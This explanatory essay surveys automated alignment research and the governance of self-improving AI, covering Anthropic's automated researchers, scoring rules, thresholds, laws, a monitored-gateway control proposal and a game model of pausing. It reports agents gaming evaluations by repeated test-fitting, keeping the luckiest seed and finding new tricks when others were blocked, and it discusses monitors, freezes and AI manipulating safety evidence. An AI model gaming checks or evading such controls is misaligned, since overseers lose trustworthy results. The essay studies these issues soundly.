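Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the gap between the teacher's score and the score reached with correct labels. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and closed 97% of it. If the teacher scored 60 and correct labels gave 80, the researchers' method would score 64.6 and the agents' 79.4. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

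The agents designed and ran their own experiments and shared their findings. They did much better when people gave each one a different starting direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas. Anthropic acknowledges that people had also chosen the problem and the scoring.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Wen and his co-authors had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. But the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data, so its success didn't come only from fitting the test.

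One of the agents' ideas transferred poorly to a large model. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, they gained 0.5 points, which could be noise. The method they tried had earlier scored 0.78, while another had scored 0.97. They suspect the signal they extracted from the larger model was too weak, so a better attempt might succeed. Still, an idea that works on a 4-billion-parameter model may depend on quirks of that model and its data.

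### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and leaking private information. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the models' general ability.

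The score combines three to five benchmarks for each failure. If $c_i$ is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on benchmark *i*, the score is the geometric mean

$$\left(c_1c_2\cdots c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

A method that achieves 80% on two benchmarks and 0% on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 53%. This scoring rule makes it hard to win by exploiting one test.

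The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, and none of the reported results came from those attempts.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not see results and try again, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a head-to-head comparison.

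In the test most relevant to successors, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The training used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that very audit, while a released model has to behave well in many other respects. The researchers also did not check whether the gains from their methods survive extensive later training, which a self-improving system would undergo.

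A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The word "well-characterized" matters because agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark. Chen and his co-authors also expect some failures to appear only over days of work, which would make each experiment slow. Safety could then keep improving but fall behind capability.

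### Judging research that has no answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can help decide which safety research is worth doing by asking them which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers would prefer. The researchers who provided the labels discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements in which they were highly confident.

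On the resulting 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than guessing.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the model did little thinking and no web search. More effort might well improve both the human and model scores. Baig and colleagues measure agreement with researchers, but a proposal that most researchers dislike can turn out to be right.

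Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that weak judgement could be dangerous even if no agent is trying to cause harm. They say alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents could produce a convincing safety assessment with unnoticed errors, or draw an overconfident conclusion from correct results. A company might then deploy a misaligned system in good faith.

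They give four reasons why this could be worse with AI than with human researchers. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the ones that remain are those reviewers tend to miss. AI mistakes may not look like the human mistakes reviewers know. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. And agents that share weights or training data may all make the same mistake.

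Agreement between reports is weaker evidence of safety when they share a blind spot. Suppose five reports each have a 20% chance of wrongly calling a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in 3,000. If a shared blind spot means they are always wrong together, the chance is one in five.

The August experiment largely avoids these problems because benchmarks decide which method wins, although people still had to choose the benchmarks. A full safety case cannot avoid them, since someone must judge whether the benchmarks cover the right dangers and whether the evidence as a whole supports the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably. But developers would have to train these agents on human judgements, and on *TASTE* even experienced researchers matched the preferred answer only about three-quarters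 of the time. An agent trained on such judgements might learn to produce whatever safety researchers find persuasive.

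## Thresholds, laws and pauses

Even if neither people nor models can judge safety research reliably, somebody has to decide whether a self-improving system should go further. For now, that decision is mostly made by the company that owns the system. The largest developers have published thresholds, which are levels of capability or speed at which they say they will take extra precautions.

### Anthropic's threshold

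Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models to improve at twice the earlier rate.
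2. The automation of research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. Because AI progress multiplies, that is a bigger change than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. Two such years make an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the rest:

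$$\frac{9^2}{3}=27=3^3$$

That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year.

Anthropic crosses the threshold only if its progress is both twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. If a company's benchmark index rose by 10 points a year on average before AI helped significantly, and by 12 during its best stretch, the index would have to rise by 24 points a year, not 20. METR found that Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as it did in a single earlier period, which does not settle whether it has crossed the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra compared that finding with the policy and concluded that the company already had.

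### From "less than two" to "met"

Anthropic's account changed quickly. According to Brinsa, METR had calculated 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" in the August risk report. But Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, the date the report covers. METR mainly objected that the public could not tell how close the call was.

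Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The statement concerned Model 2, which Anthropic was using but had no plans to release.

Later changes appeared in Anthropic's share sale documents. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Zinner reports, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current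 ones. The two statements can both be true because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

Allowing expectations to count is sensible. If it takes three models, released two months apart, to establish that a benchmark trend has changed, the company would recognise a doubling in the pace of progress six months late. By then it would have made what was a year's progress at the old pace. But a forecast is even harder to check than a trend, and Anthropic has not said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

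### What happens at the threshold

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop or slow down at this point. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. It also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious training data and worrying behaviour by people or models.

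The last measure matters most for oversight. Anthropic warns in the share documents, quoted by Zinner, that using Claude may leave it with processes that no group of people can easily understand and control. Logs help with this problem, but the company would be relying on AI to read them.

Another planned measure is less relevant to self-improvement than its place on the list suggests. Anthropic said it would become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met. The comparison covered classifiers that block help with biological weapons. These classifiers are very important, but they provide little evidence about whether people can follow what a research agent is doing to its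 successor.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its own commitments. Each developer should make a strong case that its models have no dangerous goals, and that even its chief executive could not misuse them to cause a catastrophe. Since AI may by then have produced much of the evidence, the developer should also consider whether AI has manipulated it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own, although earlier versions of its policy promised to reduce the company's own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

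OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew their lines in other places in the frameworks they published in 2025.

| | Test based on ability | Test based on speed | Time for a year's progress at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost | Twice the fastest rate sustained without much AI help | 6 months |
| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" level | A superhuman research agent | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | 2.4 months |
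| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Could replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | A substantial speed-up, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | About 6 months |

OpenAI also has a lower "High" level, which a model reaches when it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Its upper level requires a much greater speed-up than Anthropic's but carries a stricter consequence, because OpenAI undertook to halt further development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. A company improving its models three times as fast as before would have crossed two of these thresholds but not the third. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) warn that such differences make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has crossed a threshold, and could start a race to the bottom. They propose a method for deriving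 common thresholds.

### Separating routine development from RSI

A law or treaty would need a definition of recursive self-improvement that applies to everyone. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, uses a two-step definition in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements.

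Two familiar cases count as routine under this definition. AlphaEvolve made Gemini cheaper to train but not more capable, so it does not meet the first condition. The puzzle-solver that Amazon's agents trained did not go on to train the next model, so it does not meet the second. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a laboratory demonstration in a sandbox, arguably meets both. It is debatable whether the definition also covers a large company where Claude leads a quarter of the research and people approve the results.

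In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series for the institute, Jackson also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. That may be the more useful question for a regulator, because access and human control vary widely between systems that would share the same label. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) makes a related point about ordinary companies. Coding agents now let a software firm of any size run a loop that maintains and extends its own code. Whether that counts as RSI depends on facts such as how long the changes last and how often a person has to approve them. The bank with its payment agent could be such a firm.

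### A person at every generation

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has a more detailed proposal, which Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, summarise. They start from three things that regulators of nuclear power, aviation and finance can usually assume: people can understand the work, it moves at a pace they can follow, and somebody is accountable for it. Self-improving AI undermines all three. Their structure works like this:

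1. The research model works in a sandbox and can act only through a gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, which records every action and runs only operations that people have approved in advance.
2. Before a project starts, human researchers sort its likely actions by risk. Routine work proceeds at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model is trained or tested, needs a written case and human approval.
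3. A monitoring model from the same company checks every action. A second monitor, from a different company, has to approve everything that isn't routine and checks samples of the rest.
4. Any monitor can freeze the work at once. Only a person on an outside review panel can unfreeze it.
5. A person has to approve the creation or promotion of each successor.

The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board. A copy of the gateway's record also stays outside the company.

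The strongest part of the design is that a machine can stop the work instantly but nobody inside the company can restart it. However, the panel would need false alarms to be rare. Anthropic's automatic checks blocked roughly 650 of its agents' actions a day in August. If one in a hundred of those blocks froze a project, the panel would have six or seven freezes to resolve every day at one company.

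Ginns and his co-authors tested the structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems have done in experiments. The structure stopped three before they took effect. The designers chose the incidents and judged the results, so the exercise is better evidence that the parts fit together than that they would contain a capable model trying to get around them.

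Human approval could also become a formality. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Experienced judges already tend to defer to such programs, even in a setting they know well. The person approving an AI system's successor would face a far more persuasive system, arguing about a successor that is even more capable. The second company's monitor is meant to help, but Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would have to agree, or be required by law, to accept a competitor's model in its laboratory.

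### Which public measures bind

In early 2026, United States law addressed almost none of these issues. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* described a system that relied mostly on faith in the laboratories, with no specific legal limits on what they could do with AI that emerged from recursive self-improvement. The piece still opposed new standards at that time, citing doubt that policymakers could design good ones.

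Governments have become much more active since, but most of what they have produced is voluntary or unfinished. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported on 3 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could come to resemble the outside panel in the British proposal, but an auditor hired by a company is in a weaker position than a panel that can keep the company's project frozen.

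Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress in September that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The scope of such a ban would depend heavily on how it defined recursive self-improvement, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

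Britain has proposed an international "Manchester Compact", not yet binding, on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the country would seek the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The binding measures are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also covers catastrophic risk from models used only inside a company, where self-improvement happens. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of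 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers a company's internal testing. If they are right, a model like Anthropic's Model 2 could help build several successors before the Commission had clear authority over any of them.

None of these laws requires a company to get anyone's permission before it lets a model train its successor.

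### The case for a verified pause

A pause would give the people who oversee AI time to catch up. In the earlier example, a laboratory's engineers could check only a quarter of its output after a year and a half. If output then stays constant while review capacity keeps doubling every eighteen months, they can check about 40% after one year and all of it after three. When the old growth rates resume, the share falls back to a quarter within eighteen months. A pause therefore helps most if people use it to change those rates, for example by finding faster ways to check a successor.

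Support for slowing down has spread inside the industry. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development, but not for an immediate stop. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has continued developing AI in the meantime.

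The first difficulty is verification. A limit on the computing power used for training looks like the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can find large data centres, but by Kaplan's account a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Improvements to a scaffold or a training method are even harder to see from outside, so verifying them would need people inside the companies.

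Anthropic plans to let several independent organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how the company divides its computing power. This would be a real advance, but it would not be easy, since even METR could not confirm the company's figure for computing power spent on safety.

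Inspectors would also have to examine unreleased models. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model to develop its successor. An analyst told Axios that if everyone else paced development while Anthropic made no commitment to pause internally, Anthropic would probably reach human-level general AI first.

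That is a version of the second objection, that a pause could favour whoever does not join it. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it dropped its earlier unconditional promise. It says that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a good argument against a company stopping on its own, but a weaker one against a pause that covers every leading developer and that inspectors can verify. Ginns and colleagues agree that a moratorium would need this coverage and verification in every major jurisdiction, and they see no such agreement in sight.

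A more modest approach is to prevent thefts that would make an unplanned race worse. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers secure their critical software against theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems before rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible. A pause among three companies would achieve little if a fourth could steal their research agents and continue the work.

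### Conitzer's two-player game

Conitzer shows that the race, which people often describe as a prisoner's dilemma, is one only at some levels of risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did.

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start RSI. Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to both players. If both start, the risks add up to 2*r* if each project could go wrong by itself. If RSI is instead either safe or disastrous whoever does it, and nobody knows which, the risk is shared and the total is still *r*.

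The game is symmetrical, so the table needs to give only one player's result.

| Risk | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 3/4, added | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/4, shared | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, added | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| *r* = 3/2, shared | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Starting gives a player −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the other starts, and 1/4 instead of 0 if the other holds back. Both therefore start and get −1/2, though both would get 0 if neither started. In the second row, starting is again the better choice, but both players gain from it, so there is no dilemma.

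With *r* at 3/2 and added risks, starting is a mistake because a player who starts loses half a point whatever the other does. A player who understands this needs no treaty to hold back.

The bottom row is a coordination problem, in which each player does best by matching the other. If the other holds back, holding back gives 0 rather than −1/2, and if the other starts, starting gives −1/2 rather than −3/2. Either choice is therefore stable once both players have made it. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles anyway, the other loses nothing more by doing the same, although neither would take the risk living alone. Conitzer suspects people could get into this position by habit, as if the tenants were used to small candles and the shops now sold only large ones.

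The difference matters for a pause because the two problems need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1/4 by starting even when certain that the other will hold back. Inspections alone cannot remove this temptation, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4. In the coordination problem, players only need enough confidence in each other. If *p* is the probability that the other player holds back, holding back is the better choice when

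$$-r(1-p)>1-r,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{1}{r}$$

A player must be more than 67% sure that the other will pause when *r* is 3/2, but only more than 33% sure when *r* is 3. A pause therefore requires less trust when the shared danger is greater, and even imperfect inspections could provide enough. Anthropic's policy includes commitments that apply only when the company can be confident that competitors are doing the same. This strategy is reasonable in the coordination problem but weak in the prisoner's dilemma.

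Conitzer thinks the risks from two projects probably fall somewhere between fully additive and fully shared. If a second project adds a fraction *s* of the first one's risk, the case of *r* = 3/2 is still a coordination problem when *s* is below two-thirds. Above that, each player does best to hold back, whatever the other does.

The model has only two players, one decision and equal damage to both. Real developers face a series of small steps with no obvious button, although Conitzer points out that people could create one by defining a clear red line, as a common threshold would. The most serious omission may be disagreement over *r*, because one optimistic company can lead both to start. Suppose the risk is shared, and one company believes *r* is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The first will start regardless, and the second, expecting this, does better by its own estimate to start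 too.
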